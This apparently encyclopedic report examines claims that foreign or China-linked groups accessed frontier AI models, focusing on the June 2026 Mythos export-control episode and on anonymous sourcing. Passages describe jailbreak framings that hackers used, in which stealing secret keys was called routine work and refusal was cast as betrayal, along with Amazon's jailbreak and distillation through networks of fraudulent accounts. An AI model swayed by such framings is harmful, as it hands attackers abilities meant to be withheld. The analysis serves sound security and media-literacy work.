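# Reports that a foreign government gained access to a frontier AI model: how they are sourced, tested and acted on

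## What "access" to an AI model can mean

News outlets and officials sometimes report that a foreign government, or a group with ties to one, has gained unauthorized access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. Most of these reports involve models from three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI and Google. On 13 June 2026, for example, news broke that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company describes as better than its earlier ones at finding security flaws in software.

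Such claims are hard to assess largely because "access" covers cases that warrant very different levels of concern. A student in Shanghai who pays a reseller for an hour with a chatbot has access to it, and so does a spy agency that has copied the whole model onto its own machines.

### How people reach a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, describes them as the parameters that encode what a model can do. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to smuggle out of a company.

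Most users never touch that file. They have query access, which means they type a prompt into a website or their software sends one through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for programs to exchange data. The model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, which send back the answer. Some developers, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said the company controls all your interactions with a closed model, while an open model is a helper "you just get to take home".

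Each prompt to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can add safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round such safeguards, for example to obtain instructions for building weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Jailbreaks can be crude. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the security company Symantec captured instructions in the summer of 2026 in which hackers told a model that reading other people's secret keys was ordinary development work. In another passage, they cast the model as a devoted companion for whom refusal would be betrayal. A jailbreak of this kind lets a user get more out of a model,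 but it does not give them the weights, and it is of no use to someone who cannot send the model a prompt.

Distillation also works through queries. A developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on them, which gives the student some of the teacher's abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Toner told the senators that Google's cheaper Gemini Flash models are distilled versions of its larger ones. The dispute is over outsiders who distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms.

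A restricted model is one that the developer offers only to approved users, or that a government order bars some people from using. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, which were to use it to repair their own security. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people inside those companies probably had access. People can also get access through contractors and through cloud platforms that carry a developer's models.

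Bloomberg, whose reporting Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location with the help of information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a supplier of training data. Anthropic said it was investigating. The account does not describe anyone copying the model's weights, although the headline says that the group "leaked" the model.

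Entering a restricted model through someone else's login differs from misusing a model on public sale. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese firm that buys Claude through a reseller breaks Anthropic's terms. Toner calls distillation through such purchases a contractual violation, and one example of a wider category of misuse that providers deal with daily. The firm gets the same access as any paying customer elsewhere. A person who uses someone else's login to enter a restricted model gets abilities that the developer had decided to keep from the public, and may have broken computer-crime law.

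### Five claims under one word

Headlines about foreign access can carry any of five claims. They run here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What the holder can do | Can the developer cut it off? | Who would hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in or from a country used a model | Ask questions and keep the answers | Yes, by closing the account, though the user may open another | The developer, a cloud platform or a reseller |
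| A state-linked group used a restricted model | The same, with abilities kept from the public | Yes, once it knows which login the group is using | The developer and the customer or contractor whose login let the group in; for the group's identity, security firms and intelligence agencies |
| Someone collected a model's outputs to train another | Build a model with some of the same abilities | It can stop further collection but cannot take back the outputs | The developer for the queries; the accused laboratory for the training |
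| Someone copied the weights | Run and alter the whole model, unobserved | No | The developer, if its logs caught the transfer; otherwise the thief and whoever is spying on the thief |
| A government directed or received any of this | Whatever the underlying access allows, with a state's resources behind it | Only as far as the underlying access permits | Mainly intelligence agencies and the government itself |

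The ranking mixes terms for what someone did to the model (use, collection and copying) with terms for who did it and for whom ("state-linked" and "directed by a government"). Terms of the second kind can apply to a trivial act as easily as to a grave one. For example, "foreign government accessed AI model" would be true if a ministry clerk asked Claude to tidy up a letter.

Even when access means only using a model, closing an account may not cut the user off for long. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who spread their traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts, so that a new account replaces each one the company bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A banned user may therefore be back within the hour. The user also keeps every answer already received, which hardly matters for a chatbot but could matter a good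 deal for a model like Mythos. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An intruder with a similar list for another program could keep exploiting the flaws after losing access to the model, until the program's maker fixed them.

A claim that a state-linked group used a restricted model needs two separate findings, one about the entry and one about the group. "State-linked" means only that the speaker sees some tie to a government, which may have ordered the act, paid for it or merely tolerated it. People also infer the second finding from the first. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if some random online forum had got into Mythos, "it's already been breached by China". This is very weak evidence about China, because he was reasoning from how easy entry looked and reported no trace of a Chinese intruder, though it may be a sensible assumption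 for a security chief planning his defences.

In a distillation case, the developer can see the queries sent to its model but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It wrote that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Only the accused company knows which answers went into training and how much they helped. Toner thinks the evidence of Chinese distillation is strong, but judged it unclear from public information how much distillation contributes, and unlikely that it is the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely behind.

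The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July 2026 centered on this gap. Lawfare quoted Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as writing that Moonshot had built an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Moonshot had already denied such accusations and credited K3's gains to its own design. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that several AI researchers doubted there had been time, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had been on public sale only briefly before K3 was complete. Their doubt is about the scale of the training and doesn't address whether the queries took place. Everyone in the dispute has an interest in its outcome. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for chip export limits, which it has long supported.

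Even if every such accusation is true, distillation does not give a company the original model. It lets the company speed up or skip parts of its own training, but the company still has to do the rest. Toner was firm that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, without needing the research team or the months of training that produced it. According to RAND, the thief would need only two other things, computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them. In 2024 RAND cited an estimate that generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) costs less than half a cent, compared with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.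 The thief's prompts never reach the developer, so the developer has no account to close and no log to read. Cappos told CBS News that a model's safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once someone has its weights, because that person can bypass them.

No one can undo the loss, either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models whose developers publish the weights, points out that no one can recall or contain such a model after release. A stolen copy held by one thief is in principle easier to contain than a file on the open internet, but the developer has no practical way to delete it from a server in another country or to learn how many further copies exist. The developer can only hope that the stolen version becomes outdated.

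Claims about a government's involvement are the hardest to check from outside, and small changes in wording can greatly change their meaning. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* covered a memo that Kratsios sent to federal agencies in April 2026. The article's opening sentence says the administration accused "China-backed actors", but further down it says the memo accused "mostly China-based actors". "China-backed" means sponsorship, while "China-based" gives only a location. "Steal" in the headline refers to distillation through proxy accounts and jailbreaks. In September 2026, American agencies went further and judged the Chinese government "likely" aware of distillation by six companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That is still a weaker claim than saying the government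 directed the distillation.

A strong claim about a state's involvement can also accompany a modest claim about access. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded in August 2026 that Chinese researchers were using the outputs of American models to build systems for military purposes. If they are right, an army is benefiting from the models but has received only their outputs.

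### The public record on stolen weights

Reuters reported on 1 October 2026 that few cases of stolen weights are publicly known, though there have been many accusations of distillation. RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recovery: a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both were leaked onto the open internet, and neither is a known case of a government taking a model for itself.

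A short list of known thefts is only weak reassurance, because a competent thief leaves little evidence and a company that finds it may prefer not to disclose it. RAND's researchers had the same problem with hacking in general. Their study includes a few advanced attack methods for which they could cite no public evidence, because several experts said states had used them.

Thefts of other AI secrets are better documented than thefts of models, and are easily mistaken for them. Toner named three examples. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In the Mercor breach of spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes, roughly the size of a frontier model's weights, but the haul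 was data, much of it probably usable for training. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some know-how can be picked up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas weights are a single digital object that somebody has to copy.

Accusations of distillation are much more numerous. They include those made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic early in 2026, the White House in April and July, and the intelligence agencies in September. OpenAI's disclosure to Congress, quoted by Just Security, said DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect model outputs and used third-party routers to hide their origin. The accusations repeatedly name the same few Chinese companies, so there are fewer separate campaigns than accusations.

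No theft of frontier weights had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026, although two later stories could be mistaken for reports of one. On 23 October Help Net Security quoted Symantec's researchers on a "stolen model" that plans and drives cyberattacks. The hackers had gained unauthorized use of models through servers left open by their owners or through stolen API keys, and an owner can shut them out by locking the server or cancelling the key. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels for protecting weights, and that their models were at risk from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carried the story but cautioned that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. The rating,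 if correct, concerns how well the two companies could resist a theft by a state and is not evidence that one has happened.

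## The June 2026 report about Mythos

The claim that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos comes from Semafor, an American news site, which published it on 13 June 2026. The day before, the US government had put export controls on Mythos, and Anthropic had taken the model off the market. Semafor wrote that the White House acted "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed it". Its only source for the claim was "a person familiar with the matter".

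### The days before the article

In April, Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group under the name Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company named only 12 of the roughly 40 members, and one source said the US National Security Agency was among the others. On 2 June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations from 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new members. Outsiders therefore had no full list of authorised users to check a report of access against.

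On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. On Thursday Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of the next day. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. The letter announcing the export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and by about 10 p.m. the company had cut everyone off from Fable.

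The officials and other sources who spoke to Axios for that account discussed Amazon's jailbreak and Anthropic's attitude to it, but did not mention Chinese access. That claim first appeared in Saturday's article, as an additional reason for an order that already seemed to have a reason.

### What the source could and could not know

The sentence about the China-linked group contains three separate claims:

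- Officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos.
- Their suspicion helped bring about the export controls.
- A China-linked group really had accessed Mythos.

The unnamed person said that the White House held the suspicion and that it played a part in the decision. The person could have learned both by attending the right meetings or by hearing about them afterwards. Even if the person was in the room, remembers everything and is completely honest, the public would know only what officials believed and why they acted, not whether they were right. To judge that, the public would need to know what the suspicion was based on, such as a log of someone's queries, an intercepted message or a rumour about a customer. The White House has access to intelligence that the public doesn't, so its suspicion is some evidence, but outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is without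 knowing its basis.

The word "partly" is also vague about how much the suspicion mattered. It would be accurate if the suspicion had been decisive, or if one official had mentioned it in passing while everyone else was worried about the jailbreak.

Semafor attributed its account of Amazon's role to a separate source, "a person close to the White House", who said that Amazon had told the government about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with members of the administration. Semafor did not cite this person on China. The news site The Information had already reported Jassy's contact with the White House, and several other outlets later confirmed that part of the story from their own sources. This confirmation is not evidence about whether a group with Chinese ties used Mythos, because the two parts of the story came from different people and concern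 different events. It may still reasonably lead a reader to trust the reporters a little more.

The article's wording also gets looser as it goes on. After reporting a suspicion, Semafor wrote that it was unclear "which organization accessed the model", which assumes that one did. The next paragraph moves from a China-linked group to the Chinese government, whose access, if it had any, "could pose national security risks to the US". That paragraph ends with a warning that China could "reverse-engineer and copy the model" through distillation, although distillation passes on only some of a model's abilities. These sentences are defensible because they are hedged with "if" and "could", but someone reading quickly could conclude that the Chinese government has its own copy of Mythos. The article gives no source for that claim.

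### The gaps in the article

Semafor said it did not know how the White House had learned of the issue, which organisation had accessed the model, or how that organisation had got in. These are the facts an outsider would most want. The organisation's name would let other reporters look into its ownership and its history with the Chinese state. Knowing how it got in would show whether someone had stolen a login, bribed a contractor or received an account from Anthropic.

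Several other details are missing without any comment:

- **The version.** Two models go by the name Mythos. Glasswing members had been using Mythos Preview since April, while Mythos 5 is the model underneath Fable 5 and the one the government restricted. The article treats them as one.
- **The dates.** The access could have happened at any time from April, when people in a private chat group got into Mythos on the day of its announcement, to the evening of the order.
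- **The duration.** A single session and two months of steady use would both count as access.
- **The kind of access.** The article does not specify whether the group could only send queries or had the weights. The passage on distillation points towards queries, since anyone with the weights would gain little by distilling the model. That is an inference, and nobody in the article makes it.

Semafor also did not report that the access was unauthorised. "Accessed" can describe a customer logging in as well as a break-in. Nothing in the article connects the China-linked group with the jailbreak that Amazon found, although some retellings joined the two.

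Semafor updated the article on the day it appeared, so two versions are in circulation. The earlier one says that Anthropic "hasn't commented on whether the White House communicated the concerns". The later one adds a statement from a company spokesperson. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported the next day that, according to the spokesperson, the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with Anthropic, and the company prohibits the use of its products from within China. Accounts that say Anthropic did not comment rely on the earlier version. The statement concerns what officials told the company. Both versions make the same central claim and rely on the same person for it.

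### The Korean telecom company

Within two days reporters had found a candidate for the unnamed group. On 15 June the Washington Post reported that the administration had been considering export controls on Anthropic for weeks. The Korean journalist Seo (2026) noted in *Korean telecom company under suspicion over Anthropic export controls* that the Post cited two unnamed White House officials. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had access. One of the organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had "ties to China". Anthropic revoked the company's access.

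On the same day, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed to the White House the stronger claim that Mythos had gone to an entity in a foreign country with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described the entity as a global telecom company. Later that week, WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* identified it as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier.

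SK Telecom had announced on 4 June that it was joining Project Glasswing and would get early access to Mythos, according to Seoul Shinmun's *SK Telecom joins Anthropic's global security project Glasswing* (2026). The newspaper added that the company owned about 0.3% of Anthropic. Officials in Washington suspected a connection with China; the access itself was already public.

WIRED checked SK Telecom's filings to see what its connection to China might be. In 2004 the company set up a joint venture with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, to provide mobile internet services in China. Two years later it put $1 billion into China Unicom bonds, which became a stake of about 6.6%, and in 2009 it sold the stake back for about $1.3 billion. It still has an interest in the joint venture worth roughly $17 million. In 2024 it earned about $1.9 million in China and had seven employees there. Its parent,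 SK Group, has much more exposure to China, with large semiconductor and energy businesses there.

Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Korean carrier cited as reason for US controls on Anthropic's AI* reported that people in the Korean industry instead suspected equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. All three of the country's big carriers are said to use Huawei equipment in their fixed-line networks. The other two carriers, KT and LG Uplus, replied that they had never had access to Mythos.

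SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that "our company has no ties to China". Taken literally, this is too strong, given the joint venture and the seven employees. But nothing WIRED found suggests that the Chinese government controls the company or could have asked it for its Mythos login. A stake sold in 2009 is not enough to support the White House's phrase about direct ties to the Communist Party, and officials have not published better evidence.

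### Whether SK Telecom was the "China-linked group"

Gizmodo inferred that the telecom company was the organisation Semafor could not identify, and the inference is fairly good. Both stories concern access to Mythos by an organisation with alleged Chinese ties, and in both the administration's worry about that access contributed to the same order. A source who knew only the outline of the SK Telecom affair could easily have described it to a reporter as a China-linked group getting access. If the organisations were different, officials had two scares about China-linked access to the same model within a few weeks, and reporters have since learned a good deal about one and nothing about the other.

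That alternative is still possible. "Group" is an odd word for South Korea's largest carrier and would better fit a hacking team or a Chinese laboratory. If officials had learned of an actual intrusion through secret intelligence, they would have had good reason to talk to reporters about the telecom company and keep quiet about the intruder. A third possibility is that officials feared someone in China had reached Mythos through SK Telecom's account, though none of the reports on the company describes this.

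If Gizmodo is right, the access is a fact, because Anthropic granted it and SK Telecom announced it. It is still unclear whether the company is China-linked in any sense that matters for security, and whether anyone in China ever used Mythos. If Gizmodo is wrong, the original claim still rests on one unnamed person, and the reports about SK Telecom do not support it.

The reports also leave unclear which model SK Telecom could use and for how long. Gizmodo wrote that Glasswing members were testing Mythos Preview, while The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* described the model as Mythos 5. According to WIRED, SK Telecom received access in early June and lost it soon after the programme's expansion, which would mean it had access for only days. If it was one of the 50 organisations that already had access when Anthropic disclosed them, it may have had the model for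 longer.

### Did the suspicion help cause the order?

If the suspicion was about SK Telecom, there is now strong evidence that officials held it before the order and did not invent it afterwards to justify a decision that had drawn criticism from several countries. The best evidence comes from a person close to Anthropic, the other side in the dispute, who had no reason to help the administration's case. This person told WIRED that the White House had asked Anthropic early in June to revoke SK Telecom's access, and that the company complied at once.

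The report's part in the order is harder to establish. A person close to the administration told WIRED that the SK Telecom affair and Amazon's warning together convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to protect its best models. A person close to Anthropic said that the company saw the two as separate issues, and that the government's letter does not mention China or a Korean company. Bloomberg published a copy of the letter, so the claim about its contents can be checked. According to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026), the Commerce Department relied in the letter on its powers to control exports of technology that might end up with another country's armed forces or intelligence services. Either a worry about SK Telecom or a worry that Chinese hackers might one day use Amazon's jailbreak would fit that legal ground.

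The two sides also disagree about what happened earlier in June. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecom company. The source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic revoked the telecom company's access without any such threat. Duncan said that officials considered imposing controls and held off once Anthropic had cut the company off, which could make both accounts roughly true. Officials may have discussed the idea among themselves, or hinted at it in terms that only one side took as a threat.

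Whichever account is correct, SK Telecom had lost access to Mythos days before 12 June, so the government did not need export controls to cut it off. The affair could have mattered only as a reason to distrust Anthropic with future customers. That is compatible with "partly over suspicions", but it is much less alarming than the phrase, which suggests that the government had to shut out an intruder that night.

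Gizmodo pointed out a conflict of interest behind the Washington Post's story. Jeff Bezos owns the Post and is executive chairman of Amazon, and the story shifted some of the responsibility for the shutdown from Amazon's warning to Anthropic's earlier conduct. The Post disclosed the connection. The conflict matters less because WIRED and Axios heard much the same from their own sources, some of them on Anthropic's side.

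### The story up to December 2026

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked what risk his department had seen in leaving the models online and what analysis officials had done beforehand, and requested answers by the end of the following week. Duncan wrote that the government had not officially explained the controls by then.

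Anthropic and SK Telecom kept doing business. In July they signed a memorandum of understanding on a gigawatt-scale data centre in Korea, according to TelecomTV's *SK Group forges big tech AI alliances*. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, SK Telecom still held about 38.6 million of them, worth around $3.75 billion at the first day's closing price. It was considering a sale, which The Korea Times' *Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) attributed to its investment plans and funding needs. Anthropic evidently does not regard SK Telecom as a front for Beijing. But Anthropic has a stake in that judgment, because SK Telecom is a large shareholder and its partner on the data centre, and the judgment has no bearing on any China-linked group separate from SK Telecom.

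As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public confirmation that a China-linked group broke into Mythos, no retraction by Semafor, and no official finding either way. The later reports provide further sources for the administration's worries about SK Telecom, but none for an intrusion. If an official account exists, it is most likely to be in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which had to disclose material risks to investors, or in any reply that Lutnick's department sent to the four lawmakers.

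## How anonymous sourcing works, and what repetition adds

Semafor's claim about Mythos came from one person whom its readers cannot identify. Reporters who cover the White House or the intelligence agencies rely on anonymous sources every day, and the large news organisations have published rules for using them. These rules show roughly what a careful newsroom does and does not check before it prints such a claim.

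### What the newsroom knows and the reader doesn't

An "anonymous source" is rarely anonymous to the reporter. Normally the reporter and at least one editor know the person's name and job. Potter's *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink*, a guide to using confidential sources, gives one of the few exceptions, in which the New York Times received parts of Donald Trump's tax returns in an unmarked package. At the Associated Press (AP, 2024), an American news agency, a manager must learn the source's identity and vet the material before the story goes to the editing desk. The reporter and manager can therefore consider how the source learned of the matter, whether the source's earlier tips proved right, and what the source stands to gain from publication.

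Readers see only a label for an anonymous source, which the reporter and the source have usually negotiated. AP can normally publish information given "on background" with a description of the source's position but no name. It can use information given on "deep background" but not attribute it to anyone. Reporters ought to want a precise label, even though nervous sources want a vague one. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends replacing "an anonymous source" with something like "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing", if the source agrees, so that readers can see how the person knows.

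Semafor described its source on China as "a person familiar with the matter", which reveals almost nothing about the source. The label could fit a security official who had read the intelligence, someone at Amazon, or a lawyer who had heard the story from a client. The same article, Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), described its source on Amazon's role as "a person close to the White House", which at least shows which side the source was close to. So did the labels Axios used that week, such as "source close to Anthropic". "US official" means that the person works for the government, but it covers both a cabinet secretary and an analyst at an agency with no part in the affair.

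AP also requires reporters to explain why a source wanted anonymity and, where it matters, what the source's motive was. The explanation is often a stock phrase. Columbia Journalism Review's *NYT Internal Memo Addresses Anonymous Sourcing* (2010) quotes Phil Corbett, then standards editor of the New York Times, who complained that nearly 300 times in a year the paper had described sources as "not authorized" to speak, which he thought gave readers little or no information. Albergotti did not explain why his source on China wanted anonymity or what the source's motive was.

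### The rules at AP, Reuters and the New York Times

The Times tightened its rules on anonymous sources in 2016. In July 2015 it had cited unnamed sources to report that the Justice Department was opening a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, and then had to retreat from the claim. Executive editor Dean Baquet announced the new rules in a memo, published by the American journalism institute Poynter (2016), and accepted that the paper would lose an occasional scoop. Four months later, Corbett estimated that anonymous sourcing had fallen by around 30%, though he said precise numbers were hard to pin down (iMediaEthics, *New York Times Says Anonymous Sources have Dropped 30%*).

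The main requirements are similar to those of AP and to those in Reuters' *Standards & Values*:

| | Associated Press | Reuters | New York Times, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the source knows | Must be in a position to have direct knowledge | Must have direct knowledge if the story has no other source | Ideally first-hand, unless the paper has corroboration |
| Motive | The story must describe it when relevant | The reporter must weigh it, with the source's position and track record | The story should explain it as far as possible |
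| A second source | Routinely required; editors hold the story while reporters look for one | Preferred | One of two ways to show that the information is reliable |
| When one source is enough | Rarely, when an authoritative figure gives details that put accuracy beyond question | In exceptional cases, when a trusted source gives credible information | When the paper knows the source has first-hand knowledge |
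| Who approves | A news manager | Editors, through a special procedure for single-source stories | One of three top editors, if the main news depends on unnamed sources |

Semafor is not bound by any of these rules, and its editors may have asked every question on the list. But the Mythos claim would have been hard to justify under AP's exception for a single source, which calls for a wealth of detail. Albergotti's source either did not know which organisation had gained access and how, or did not tell him in a form he could print.

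Reuters' exception is easier to meet, and it shows a limit that all three sets of rules share. A source who attended the right meetings would have direct knowledge that officials suspected Chinese access, so an editor could approve the story in good conscience even if nobody there had direct knowledge of any such access. AP's ban on speculation would not stop the story either, because "officials suspect a break-in" is information about officials, even if the break-in itself is speculative. A newsroom can therefore follow every rule without establishing whether the break-in happened, which is what most readers care about.

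The rules do help in one respect. Reuters tells its journalists to be explicit about what they do not know, and Albergotti listed the unknowns in his article. Later accounts preserved that list less well than the rest of the article.

### The case for printing it anyway

The case for unnamed sources is strongest in stories like this one. Baquet acknowledged in his memo that unnamed sources can be unavoidable in national security reporting, because people may risk their careers or their freedom by talking. An official who confirmed on the record that an intelligence agency had caught a Chinese group using Mythos could lose a security clearance and face prosecution. Ashford-Grooms, a standards editor at the American broadcaster NPR, gives the example of reporters using unnamed sources to find out how the US bombing affected Iran's nuclear programme.

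Without anonymous sources, the public would know very little about the June order. They provided nearly everything known about the reasons for it, including the parts that embarrass the administration.

But anonymity also protects a source who is wrong or who is using the reporter. The Canadian Journalism Foundation offers the Times' coverage before the Iraq war as a warning. Times reporter Judith Miller had a source for her stories about weapons of mass destruction who had a strong interest in regime change, and the paper later conceded that it may have relied too much on a single source. A case from the late 1990s is closer to the Mythos claim. Clinton administration officials, speaking anonymously, told Times reporters that they suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, of being a spy. The officials did suspect him, so the leak was accurate in a narrow sense,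 but prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage.

Lee was at least named and could respond. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative advises against using unnamed sources for accusations, partly because the accused cannot tell who is making them. Nobody can tell from Semafor's article which China-linked group is accused, either, so no reporter could have asked the group for its side.

We can only guess at the motive of Semafor's source. The claim suited the administration, which had just taken a popular product off the market and would have benefited from a more serious reason than a jailbreak. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order at length on X that Saturday without mentioning China. This is slight evidence against a coordinated effort to spread the claim, though officials sometimes leak what they cannot say openly.

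Readers already discount anonymously sourced stories to some extent. In a 2020 Pew survey cited by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 68% of Americans said an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible. The survey question did not distinguish between an anonymous source who had read the minutes of a meeting and one who had heard a rumour.

### Ten outlets, one source

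Other outlets picked up Semafor's claim within hours. AP's rules require its reporters to try to get another organisation's anonymous material on the record, or at least confirm it themselves, before repeating it. If they still use it, they must credit the original outlet and repeat its description of the source. *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance from the American broadcast journalists' association RTDNA, also recommends giving the credit and the description. Many sites rewrite an article without trying to confirm it, because confirming a secret can take days or prove impossible, while rewriting takes minutes.

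The result is often circular reporting, in which a claim seems confirmed because many outlets carry it, although they all took it from the same place. For example, The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* credited The Verge, a technology site, which had credited Semafor, so all three reports relied on Albergotti's one source for the claim of Chinese access.

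Independent corroboration requires another person who learned of the event in a different way. This is hard to establish even when two outlets each have their own source, because the same official may have called both reporters, or two officials may have attended the same briefing and repeated the same mistake. Readers usually cannot check whether this happened.

Readers can check whether an outlet claims to have its own source, and the answer may change from one paragraph to the next. In her Fortune article the following day, Nolan wrote that a source familiar with Anthropic "told Fortune" about the 90-minute deadline for pulling the model. On China, she wrote that "Semafor also reported" the suspicion. Fortune thus had its own source for the deadline but relied on Semafor's reporting for the suspicion about China.

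### How the Mythos claim changed in the retelling

Other writers who repeated the claim added several details that Albergotti had not given, but they had no new source for them.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) supplied the version of the model. It quoted Semafor's sentence correctly as far as "had accessed", then added "the Mythos 5 model" outside the quotation marks. The order did cover Mythos 5, but naming that version narrows the period in which the group could have had access. The Examiner wrote that Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, three days before the order, so on its account the group had a few days at most, while Semafor's wording allows for any time since April. The Examiner was otherwise careful, keeping "partly" and adding "if confirmed".

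Nolan's version changed the method, saying that, according to Semafor, the government suspected the group "had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered". Neither of the two versions of Semafor's article in circulation contains that detail. It may have come from a version that has since disappeared, but more likely she merged two stories that appeared a few paragraphs apart. Amazon's researchers had found their jailbreak in Fable 5, which was on public sale, so a group that used it would not have needed to get into the restricted programme. Her version would also make the order look more sensible, because taking Fable offline would stop an attack already under way.

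Nolan also credited the claim to "unnamed sources", although only one person had spoken to Semafor about China. Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one. Here, the plural would lead Fortune's readers to assume that a second person had backed the claim. But like Albergotti, Nolan pointed out that nobody knew what evidence the government had.

CyberMaterial, a site that summarises security news, wrote that the White House "may have restricted exports" after "intelligence suggested" that a China-linked group had gained access. The word "intelligence" implies that the suspicion came from evidence collected by an agency, which Semafor never reported. CyberMaterial also applied "may" to the restrictions, which were public and certain, instead of to the access, which was in doubt.

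The Verge's *China may have accessed Mythos* differs from the original report mostly in its headline, which replaces "a group linked to China" with "China". The Verge keeps the full phrase in the text and warns that the White House had not confirmed the report. It also points out that Sacks had said nothing about China, so a retelling can add something useful when its writer looks beyond the original article.

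These changes could all have been made in good faith. Each made the story a little more definite or easier to follow, as rewriting under time pressure tends to do. But someone who read several accounts over the weekend, and noticed that the newer ones included a model number, a method of attack and a reference to intelligence, could wrongly conclude that reporters had been confirming the story.

### Senator Warner and the classified systems

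Another claim about Mythos went through the same process that month, but a better-informed source did eventually address it. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a banking committee hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, had told him this. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) noted that Warner was arguing that developers should have to submit frontier models for testing before release.

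On paper, the sourcing was far better than Semafor's. Warner, a named senator with access to classified information, was speaking in public and citing Rudd, a named general whose job was to know. But Warner was recalling a conversation about a test he had not run, and Rudd had presumably summarised other people's work.

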